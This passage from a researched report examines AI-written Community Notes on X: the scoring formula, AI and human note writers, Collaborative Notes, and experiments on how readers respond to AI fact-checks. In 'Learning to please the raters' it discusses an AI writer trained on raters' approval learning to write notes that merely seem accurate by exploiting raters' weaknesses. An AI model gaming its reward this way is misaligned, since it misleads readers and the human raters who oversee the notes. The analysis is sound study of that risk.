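With 100 ratings, Note B scores 0.5 × 100 ÷ 109, or 0.46, and still appears. With ten equally favourable ratings it would score only 0.26, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40. A note that everyone on both sides called helpful would need nine ratings to reach it. That is close to the minimum on X, where Miller and colleagues say a note generally needs at least ten ratings to succeed. Of the June notes still without a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten.

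The penalty makes it harder for a few allies to get a note approved, but it also holds back notes that raters like. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring system and found about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed with enough further ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old received no more ratings from established contributors after their first day.

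An extra "helpful" vote can lower a note's score. Suppose the rater has a leniency of 0.3 and shares the note's viewpoint, which adds another 0.2. The formula subtracts both amounts and the overall mean of 0.2 from the vote's value of 1, leaving 0.3 as evidence of helpfulness. That is below the 0.40 threshold, so a note that had only just qualified would no longer qualify.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule approved 75% of the notes X had approved, plus about 36,000 others. X has also loosened its own system since late 2025 by letting a second scoring model publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. Any note's status can change for two weeks after the note is created, and then it locks.

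The vote controls only what X displays. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false AI-written note that spread as a screenshot before volunteers had finished rating it. The note was attached to a video of a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. The AI writer later corrected itself, but a correction on X does little for people who saw the screenshot elsewhere.

### Writers built outside X

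Independent AI note writers work with much less filtering. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes one run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between November 2025 and January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, a number limited by the researchers' budget for AI models.

The system gives the post, its images and any quoted text to xAI's Grok-4-fast, which searches the web and X for evidence. Grok is instructed to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for information about the author and readers' reactions so that the system doesn't mistake a joke for a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decides whether a note is warranted. It rejected 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest it wrote a note, which then had to pass checks on its link, length and ClaimOpinion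 score.

This left up to 64% of posts with a note. In X's largest feed, the Community Writer submitted notes on fewer than 8% of the posts that reached its writing models. Part of the difference arises because Li and Bakker's MIT writer received only posts that enough users had flagged. Their system also decides mainly by whether a post is misleading and whether good evidence exists, while X's gives the most weight to whether a note would succeed. X's approach saves raters' time, but it makes accurate but unpopular notes less likely to reach a vote.

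A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note. *World's First AI Community Note* (Young) describes an independent AI note writer that opens the cited page and has Claude Sonnet 4 compare its text with the draft, because language models often invent links. Companies run the same kind of grounding check on chatbot answers. The journalist Alex Mahadevan limits his AI note writer to US politics and elections and publishes every step it takes, so outsiders can see at which step it rejects a post (*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*).

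Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterms. It looks for note requests about elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta still approves every note before it goes to the raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that getting the facts was harder than expected.

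State and local government websites and social networks often block bots. An election official might explain an odd-looking video in a public Facebook post that the bot can't read. The bot then can't use the explanation until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it somewhere the bot can reach. Better language models won't fix this lack of access. They also won't help with breaking news, since on election day the officials who could explain a suspicious ballot-counting video are busy running the election.

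A note may fail to win approval even when its evidence is good. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread on X that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. It came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was still updating its figures. The news agency, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the allegations of rigging. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that about fifty notes were written to debunk the claim and none won approval. The formula can't distinguish a dispute over a checkable fact from a difference of opinion. If one side rejects a note, the formula gives it a strong viewpoint score and a low helpfulness score, however good its sources are.

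Outsiders also pay for things that X's staff get free. DiResta's bot could read posts on X only if DiResta paid for access to the network's data or for Grok. That access matters because X is one of the sources that notes cite most. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and obeys the same rules as every other AI writer. In *Briefing* (2026), written with Alexios Mantzarlis for the publication Indicator, DiResta counters that X can afford to draft notes on a scale that would be expensive for an unpaid volunteer.

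Six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September 2026. In May, Indicator described the people behind the leading AI writers as hobbyists and researchers, and it became clear only in the autumn that X operated the six accounts. X tells users that notes don't represent its viewpoint and that its staff can't edit them. Raters still decide which notes appear, but X's software now writes most of the notes they approve.

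### Collaborative Notes

In the systems described so far, raters can accept or reject an AI's note but can't tell it what to change. On 5 February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, which lets contributors suggest changes. When a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one, and other contributors rate it and suggest improvements. At first, only contributors with a good record of writing helpful notes could start a collaborative note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

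Grok reads the post, the replies, any images or video, and existing notes before it drafts a note. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on an AI estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again up to ten times. The scoring formula runs after a note has five ratings.

The system then decides whether to revise the note based on whether the story has changed, whether the suggestions are worth adopting and whether a new version would be meaningfully different. A version rated not helpful is easy to replace, but one rated helpful stays unless it proves inaccurate or there is a very strong case for changing it. Contributors find out whether the system used their suggestions.

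For *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026. The dataset contains 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections, extra context and criticism of sources. It rarely acted on opinions about whether a post deserved a note under X's policies. The researchers used another Grok model with X's own prompt to identify which suggestions Grok had adopted, so these findings depend on an AI's reading of each edit.

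Notes generally became more helpful with revision, though not at every step, and notes with more versions improved more. The largest gains followed suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, particularly when they came from more active contributors. For the flood photo, a user might point out that Grok had named the wrong earlier storm, which would matter more than fixing the wording or adding a detail.

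The evidence on what drives improvement is limited, because only 285 revisions had both an adopted suggestion and scores for the versions before and after. Some of the average gain could also be chance. The system replaces badly rated versions most readily, and a version that scored low through bad luck is likely to be followed by one that scores higher.

Despite the revisions, Collaborative Notes reached "rated helpful" status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and De and colleagues identify a lack of ratings as a main reason. X may make this worse by treating each new version as a separate note, since a revision then probably has to overcome the penalty for few ratings again. Most Collaborative Notes were also on posts that had attracted no other kind of note, where fewer people may have been willing to rate one.

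## How AI-written notes compare with human-written ones

Raters on X approve AI-written notes about as often as human-written notes on the same posts, and they reject the AI-written ones less often. The large studies all measure ratings, so it is less clear whether the AI-written notes are more accurate. These studies cover all kinds of posts, both human-made and AI-made.

### One AI writer against people on the same posts

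The closest comparison is Li and Bakker's field test of their MIT writer. The writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Only 814 of the posts had both AI-written and human-written notes. The 108,169 ratings came from 42,521 ordinary Community Notes volunteers.

On the simplest measure, human-written notes did better, with 18.0% reaching "rated helpful" against 13.1% of AI-written notes. But people could write a note as soon as a post appeared, while X showed the post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22.

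This matters because X's formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's approximation, a note with 51 ratings needs a helpfulness of 0.47 to pass the 0.40 threshold, while a note with 22 ratings needs 0.56. An AI note could therefore stay hidden even if it was rated more helpful than a human note that was shown.

Individual ratings avoid this problem, so Li and Bakker treat them as their main evidence. Their statistical model accounts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint. Among raters at the political centre, human notes averaged about 0.79 on X's scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes averaged about 0.10 higher. The gap was almost the same on the 814 shared posts alone.

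In another analysis, Li and Bakker reran X's scoring formula using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged all of that post's notes. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Hardly any notes of either kind passed the threshold, because each had only about eight ratings left.

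They also compared notes with at least 30 ratings, and AI and human notes that appeared within an hour of each other on the same post:

| Notes compared | Rated helpful, AI | Rated helpful, human | Rated not helpful, AI | Rated not helpful, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
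| Ratings from common raters only | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

When AI and human notes get similar exposure, the AI notes no longer trail in approvals, but they don't clearly lead either. Their lower rejection rate is a more consistent finding, though it rests on small numbers. In the one-hour comparison, which covers only 12% of the AI's notes, raters rejected 4 AI notes and 13 human ones.

The ten-point advantage of AI notes also shrinks when the same person rates both notes. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which someone had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. The AI note scored higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, a lead of 2.6 points for AI notes. Reading the first note may affect how people rate the second, since they already know what is wrong with the post, and that could hide a real difference in quality.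 The order in which people read the notes is unknown, so the true advantage could lie anywhere between 2.6 and ten points.

### Right-leaning raters and AI-made content

The AI's advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, and their model estimated the advantage at 9.8 points among neutral raters, 9.5 on the left and 1.2 on the right. Simple averages were more favorable to the AI, with right-leaning raters calling the average AI note helpful 73% of the time and the average human note 67%.

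A version of the model that uses each rater's exact viewpoint score gives:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

The advantage of AI-written notes is 0.11 for a left-leaning rater at −0.3 and 0.06 for a right-leaning rater at +0.3. It disappears at about +0.55 on the right, but not until about −1.0 on the left. Because a note needs support from both sides, higher ratings from the centre and left help it less than the average advantage suggests.

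The choice of sources might explain some of this, though nobody has shown that links to news outlets put right-leaning raters off. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, while people cited them in 1.6% and 1.1%. People cited X itself most often, in 18.7% of their notes.

The AI's estimated advantage also varied by subject. It was 17 points on health and medicine and 15 on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated content, the subject most relevant to model output, it was 3 points and not statistically significant.

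That last estimate comes from only about 70 posts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +11 points, so the AI might have had no advantage on this subject, or an advantage as large as its usual one. Li and Bakker point out that their AI writer had no reverse image search and no access to SynthID, Google's tool for detecting AI-made content. The lack of these tools probably kept it from writing some notes, since people wrote notes on 73% of the posts about AI-generated content that it skipped for lack of evidence.

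In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) is more optimistic about AI's ability to spot fakes. Across all AI writers on X, 39.4% of notes carried the tag "manipulated media", compared with 13.3% of human notes, and Purnell interprets this as a likely sign of a natural advantage for AI. But writers tag their own notes, so the share shows how often AI writers alleged manipulation, not how often they were right. The AI writers may also have seen more suspicious footage. In Li and Bakker's sample, 41% to 49% of the posts with an AI note contained video, compared with 26% of the posts that only people had annotated.

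### Results for the whole platform

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers 423,915 Community Notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Purnell found 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 31,464 of the notes. Of the AI-written notes, 18.0% reached "rated helpful", about twice the 8.9% rate for human-written notes. Purnell also draws on Community Notes to argue against European-style content rules and for a federal law that would override state rules on AI content in narrow areas, such as moderation and fact-checking.

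This seems to contradict the MIT result, in which the 18.0% was for human notes. The main difference is which posts the notes were written on. Purnell compares AI notes with all human notes on X, including those on obscure posts that few raters would see. AI writers mostly get posts that users have already flagged. On the flagged posts in the MIT study, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes do across the platform. The selection of posts could therefore produce a gap of this size even if the AI notes were no better.

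The human total also includes notes in which the writer marked the post as not misleading. X doesn't display these notes, and AI writers don't have the option to write them. They make up 17.6% of human notes, and without them the human rate would be about 10.9%.

Purnell tries to isolate quality with a "verdict success rate", which ignores notes still waiting for a decision:

verdict success rate = notes rated helpful ÷ (notes rated helpful + notes rated not helpful)

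The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. The same calculation on the MIT data, where both write on the same posts, gives 92% for the AI and 81% for people, so about half of the 20-point gap remains. Some of the gap could arise because the Community Writer deletes weak notes early, which removes failures from the calculation. If it was already doing this before March 2026, Purnell's rate for AI notes is too high.

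Purnell also uses this rate to predict that 6,193 of 7,040 waiting AI notes, or 88%, would succeed if more people rated them. That seems too high, because notes that get a verdict quickly are probably on clearer or more popular posts than those still waiting. Only a third of the waiting notes that Laprevotte studied would have passed with more ratings like those they already had, although that group included human notes and was selected by a different rule.

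AI's share of notes grew so fast that the published figures can look inconsistent:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | Proposed notes, all AI writers | 7.4% |
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | Notes rated helpful, all AI writers | 13.9% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Visible notes, eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
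| Miller and colleagues | 2–29 June 2026 | Proposed notes, X's Community Writer only | 41% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2–29 June 2026 | Notes rated helpful, X's Community Writer only | 52% |

Indicator's "half of the notes" refers only to notes that users could see, not to everything AI accounts proposed. Its eight accounts probably included several that ran X's Community Writer, so the May and June figures likely describe much the same activity. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share over time and includes notes that AI and people wrote together, which X's June figures exclude.

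X's figures come from people who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were assessing their own product, but outsiders can check the counts because the notes and ratings are public. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer's successful notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes in June, while the writer used 22% of contributors' ratings. That means it needed about a quarter as many ratings per successful note as everyone else combined. Purnell had earlier found that AI writers as a group needed 304 ratings per successful note, compared with 908 for people.

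AI writers therefore seem to use volunteers' time well. Part of the time saved comes from X's filters and deletions, which stop weak notes from collecting ratings, rather than from better writing. Human-written notes could benefit from the same filtering and deletion. X's team acknowledges this in its comparison of low-quality notes, where it simulates what would have happened if its deletion model had also removed other writers' weak notes.

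The share of AI notes that succeeded seems to have fallen as volume rose. The 24 AI accounts in Purnell's study never wrote more than about 8,100 notes a month, and 18.0% of their notes succeeded. In four weeks of June, the Community Writer made about 40,000 submissions, of which about 9% succeeded. By then it was working through much larger feeds, where fewer posts attract enough raters.

X describes AI notes as an addition to human ones. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of notes rated helpful rose by 86%. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Some people may instead have stopped writing because the AI was usually faster. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone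 else had proposed a note.

A rough calculation suggests that AI notes displaced some human ones. For every 100 notes a day that succeeded before AI writers arrived, 186 succeeded a year later. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, everyone else produced about 89 of those, 11% fewer than before. Purnell found no decline in the number of notes people proposed, but that study ended when AI still wrote only an eighth of each month's notes. By either account, most of the growth was new coverage.

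### Whether helpful notes are accurate

None of these studies had experts check whether the AI notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which experts evaluated AI-written fact-checks, but it tested a system outside X. The evidence that AI notes on X are accurate comes almost entirely from volunteers' ratings.

The often-cited figure of 97% accuracy for Community Notes comes from a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged notes about COVID-19 vaccines. (Laprevotte gives the figure as 98%.) The study appeared more than a year before X allowed AI writers. It also covered a subject with a great deal of solid research, so it offers little guidance on notes about election rumours or fake videos, whether people or AI write them.

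The closest thing to an accuracy measure for AI notes is the "incorrect" tag, which raters can select when they rate a note "not helpful". In Purnell's data, raters selected it in 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. Since AI notes got slightly fewer "not helpful" ratings, the tag appeared in about 10% of all ratings on AI notes and 11% on human ones. Li and Bakker also found no significant difference in the use of this tag on posts that had both kinds of notes.

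Raters thus see AI and human notes as about equally accurate, but raters can be wrong. Some may call a note incorrect because they dislike its conclusion, and others may trust a false note because it links to a respectable site. Matching human notes is also a modest standard. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) reports that professional fact-checkers saw promise in community fact-checking but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication.

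Raters do reject some accurate notes. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes in Purnell's data, appearing in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, against 42.4% for human notes. Two of the AI notes were accurate but useless to readers. One correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. The other established that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there.

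Accurate notes can also fail to win approval because of politics. About fifty notes on the claim that Spencer Pratt received zero votes in Los Angeles failed because, as DiResta puts it, raters "couldn't agree on verifiable facts". A low approval rate for notes on a politically divisive subject is therefore weak evidence that the notes are poor.

Approving a false note is the more dangerous mistake, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI-written notes. AI drafts do contain errors. The false note on the "No Kings" protest, described in CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), claimed that new footage of crowds in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, so the vote worked as intended, but Senator Ted Cruz still repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

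An audit would not have to be very large. Suppose that, among notes rated helpful, 97% of the human-written ones and 94% of the AI-written ones were accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, fact-checkers would need to judge about 750 notes of each kind, ideally without knowing who wrote them. If each note contained one claim, this would cost about $11,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid in Japan.

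### Learning to please the raters

The lack of an accuracy check matters more when a company trains its AI on raters' approval, as X did with CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two writing models. This training rewards accurate notes, but it also rewards notes that only seem accurate because they have a calm tone, cite a well-known source and express no doubt. Raters who don't open the link may be unable to tell the difference.

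The reasons raters give are consistent with this worry, since the AI notes' advantage was in qualities that a reader can see at a glance. Li and Bakker found that, on the same posts, raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for their sources (58.2% against 51.2% of favourable ratings) and neutral language (48.3% against 45.5%). Raters also complained less about bias and speculation in the AI notes, but they called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often.

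The advantage may still reflect a real difference in quality. Good sources help make a note reliable, and the AI's sources scored higher on independent ratings of news sites, although those ratings covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of people's. Li and Bakker also tested whether simple features of the text could explain the better ratings. AI notes were harder to read, less abusive and a third longer, and they contained more links. Adjusting for these differences reduced the ten-point advantage only to about nine. Human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but AI notes with more links didn't, so the AI couldn't have gained much by adding links.

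Li and Bakker built the MIT writer from general-purpose models that they did not train on raters' approval. The only step that drew directly on past ratings was a final check with X's ClaimOpinion model. The writer's notes still did well with raters, so AI notes don't need such training to be popular. This is less reassuring about X's own writer, which has had far more opportunity to learn raters' weaknesses.

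X's main defence is that people make the final decision. Raters who usually disagree must both approve a note, so a misleading note that persuades one side may still fail with the other. The vote and X's screenshot checks should catch partisan spin and many bad links. They would be less likely to catch a plausible mistake that neither side has a reason to question, such as a wrong date for an old photograph.

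Using AI as an extra judge of helpfulness would not solve the problem. Purnell proposes AI raters, with less weight than human ones, to help clear the backlog of notes. But *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and Kan, 2026), which presents another system for drafting notes, reports a correlation of only 0.45 between an AI judge's scores and people's helpfulness ratings, which means the AI's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from disagreement among the people, since the evaluation used only two human judges. Even an AI that predicted ratings perfectly would repeat the raters' mistakes.

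### Posts that never get a note

A reliable note can only help readers if it appears. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard checked X posts that spread false claims about the vote and found no Community Note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had a note, which implies a sample of about 188. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. At least four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those had a note.

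The 93.1% miss rate is for Community Notes as a whole, not for AI writers alone. NewsGuard chose posts whose claims it considered false, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes them as a sample, so the rate doesn't apply to all falsehoods on X. It does show that large numbers of AI notes have not solved the problem of unflagged false claims about the midterms, since X's own AI writer had been producing about half of all helpful notes since at least June.

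Other samples give different rates. Indicator looked at material that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and put the share with a corrective note at 20.5% on X and 3.0% on Instagram. Many of those notes probably predate the growth of AI writing. Election claims may also be harder to get notes on than AFP's usual mix, because raters divide along party lines.

A post can lack a visible note either because nobody wrote one or because raters didn't approve one. In Wack and Warren's data from January and February 2026, 84.4% of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check had no proposed note, and another 12.3% had at least one proposed note but none displayed. Many of these posts were accurate, so the percentages aren't miss rates. Popular posts got more proposed notes but only slightly more displayed ones. Posts with a proposed note had 33.6% of all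 the likes in the sample, and posts with a displayed note had 5.3%.

AI writers can contribute most on posts that nobody has written a note for, provided they choose to write one. People later got notes approved on 7.8% of the posts that the MIT writer had judged not to need one, and on 12.2% of those where it had found too little evidence. These missed opportunities made up about 3% of all the posts it considered, so it missed relatively few successful notes by being cautious.

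More drafts will help less on posts where raters are already split. Purnell found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached "rated helpful", compared with 5.7% of human ones, so AI writers may win over some divided raters, but they may also have picked easier political posts. NewsGuard's published figures don't include how many of its roughly 175 posts without a visible note had proposals waiting for approval, so it is impossible to tell how many another AI writer could have helped.

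## How people respond to AI-written fact-checks and labels

An accurate fact-check is useful only if it moves people's beliefs in the right direction. Researchers measure this as *discernment*, which is how much more a person believes true statements than false ones. A label that reduced belief in true and false statements equally would leave discernment unchanged.

### The headline experiment

The best-known test used political news headlines rather than model output. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 published headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Participants saw either no fact-check, a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, a button that revealed ChatGPT's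 fact-check, or a fact-check written by a person.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other two. Yet people who saw its checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no checks. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The human-written checks raised discernment by 18 points. They also raised discernment in sharing decisions by 9 points, while ChatGPT's checks had almost no effect on it.

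Most of the problems were with the true headlines. ChatGPT rated only 3 of the 20 as true, 4 as false and 13 as unsure. Belief in the four rated false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines rated unsure rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". Averaged over all 20 headlines of each kind, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell.

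ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts of "false" did little to make up for this, since DeVerna and colleagues report no significant drop in belief in those headlines. The human checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either. Nearly all their benefit came from raising belief in true ones, by 15.6 points. Many participants presumably doubted the false headlines already, so a checker could help mainly by confirming the true ones, and ChatGPT was worst at that. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as an error and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, close to chance.

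The experiment is a poor test of whether people or AI should write fact-checks. The human-written checks opened with a clear and correct verdict, such as "The above claim is True", and then vouched for the publisher or questioned its reliability. An AI that was always right and equally clear might have done as well. The timing also differed, because the researchers added the human checks at reviewers' request and tested them in 2024, a year after the other conditions.

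Making the checks optional didn't help. When ChatGPT had correctly labeled a headline false, people who opened its check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The checks may not have caused this difference, since participants chose which ones to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already formed an opinion and wanted to confirm it, or to see whether the AI was wrong.

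### Newer models

The ChatGPT checks came from GPT-3.5 in March 2023, so they were far less accurate than current models can be. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test using GPT-5.1 with live web search. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. Participants in the first of two studies used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot, while those in the second chose one. The chatbot was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline.

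| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline "false", participants' trust in it fell at least as much as when the chatbot correctly called a false headline "false". This may be partly because participants trusted true headlines more to begin with, but they clearly didn't discount the chatbot's false alarms. They were better at resisting a wrong verdict of "true", which raised trust at most half as much as a correct one.

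The chatbot still helped participants overall because it was usually right. Based on the first study's figures, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would widen by about 1.4 points if the chatbot judged 88% of true headlines and 90% of false ones correctly and gave the opposite verdict on the rest. Its verdicts lowered trust in false headlines about equally whether or not participants thought it shared their politics.

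These results are more encouraging than the 2023 ones, but the two experiments are not strictly comparable. The experiment by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from participants thinking again or doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so it could often find the answer already published.

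Verdicts of "unverifiable" also affected trust differently from ChatGPT's "unsure". They lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points in the first study and 0.66 in the second. A chatbot that has searched the web and found nothing gives readers a reason to doubt a headline, while the 2023 model often just responded that it had no information. The effect on true headlines was inconsistent: trust fell by 0.63 points in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second.

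Any benefit from AI fact-checks may be limited to the claims people discuss with the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it.

### How a good checker can leave readers no better off

Half of the headlines in these experiments were false, while most claims in a current chatbot's answers are true. This difference affects how much a reader can gain from a checker.

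Suppose a chatbot makes 2,000 claims and 100 of them (5%) are wrong. A reader who believes everything makes 100 mistakes. A checker with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, better than most of those described earlier, would flag 95 of the wrong claims and 95 of the 1,900 correct ones. A reader who rejects every flagged claim and believes the rest would still make 100 mistakes, believing 5 wrong claims and rejecting 95 correct ones.

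| What the reader does | Wrong claims believed | Correct claims rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects every flagged claim | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Rejects half of the flagged claims at random | 52.5 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Looks at the evidence, then rejects 80% of the wrong claims flagged and 20% of the correct ones | 24 | 19 | 43 |

Trusting the checker less reduces the reader's total mistakes only if the reader can tell its good flags from its bad ones. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A patient who rejects a correct drug dose and calls a pharmacist loses a few minutes, while one who believes a wrong dose could end up in hospital. A checker that leaves the total at 100 may therefore still be worth having for medical answers.

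If half the headlines in a set were false, a reader who followed the same checker would misjudge only 5% of them, probably far fewer than most people would misjudge on their own. Gains measured on headlines therefore may not carry over to chatbot answers.

### Links, disclaimers and highlights on chatbot answers

Two experiments measured how often people followed an AI's correct and incorrect answers. In the first, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

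In the second, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 Americans answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. One group also saw a reminder to verify the information, and another saw red and pink highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
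|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Factual questions | Source links | 73% | 68% |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Factual questions | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Logic questions | No label | 66% | 56% |
| Logic questions | General disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Logic questions | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |

(The rows on logic questions cover only cases in which the person had first chosen a different answer from the AI's. On the factual questions, people followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

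Explanations made people follow the AI's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Source links made people follow correct answers more often and wrong answers less often, and raised their overall accuracy from about 45% to 53%. The links were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one under a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the correct answer.

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. A checker that pointed out such contradictions might help more than a general warning, since readers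 could confirm them from the answer itself.

The disclaimer did surprisingly well on the logic questions. People followed wrong advice less often and correct advice no less often, although neither change was clearly significant on its own. The highlights reduced reliance on wrong advice more, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. Neither label significantly improved final scores. On a second task, estimating quantities, neither clearly helped people decide when to follow the AI.

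Highlights worked better in earlier experiments. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who compared products with an AI search tool spotted more wrong information and made more accurate decisions when colours marked doubtful passages. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had overrated a faulty answer trusted it less once colours marked its errors.

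The researchers in the 2024 study wrote both the answer and the scores by hand. A real checker would highlight some correct phrases and miss some errors. The highlights on the logic questions had another weakness because a word can be improbable without being false.

Highlighting the evidence for an answer can also mislead people. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with highlights linking the answer to facts in the question. The students worked faster with the highlights but found wrong answers more convincing.

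Readers may need to know what to do about a doubtful passage as well as where it is. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that ranks doubtful passages in a long AI answer, explains the concern and suggests a response. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues. The sample is small, but the result fits the last row of the table of reader mistakes, where readers gain by examining the flags.

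### Confidence scores and a second model's verdict

Many products could show how confident the AI is instead of flagging particular sentences. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with 5,151 American users of AI. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Some answers had a mark showing high or low confidence, which could appear on both correct and incorrect answers.

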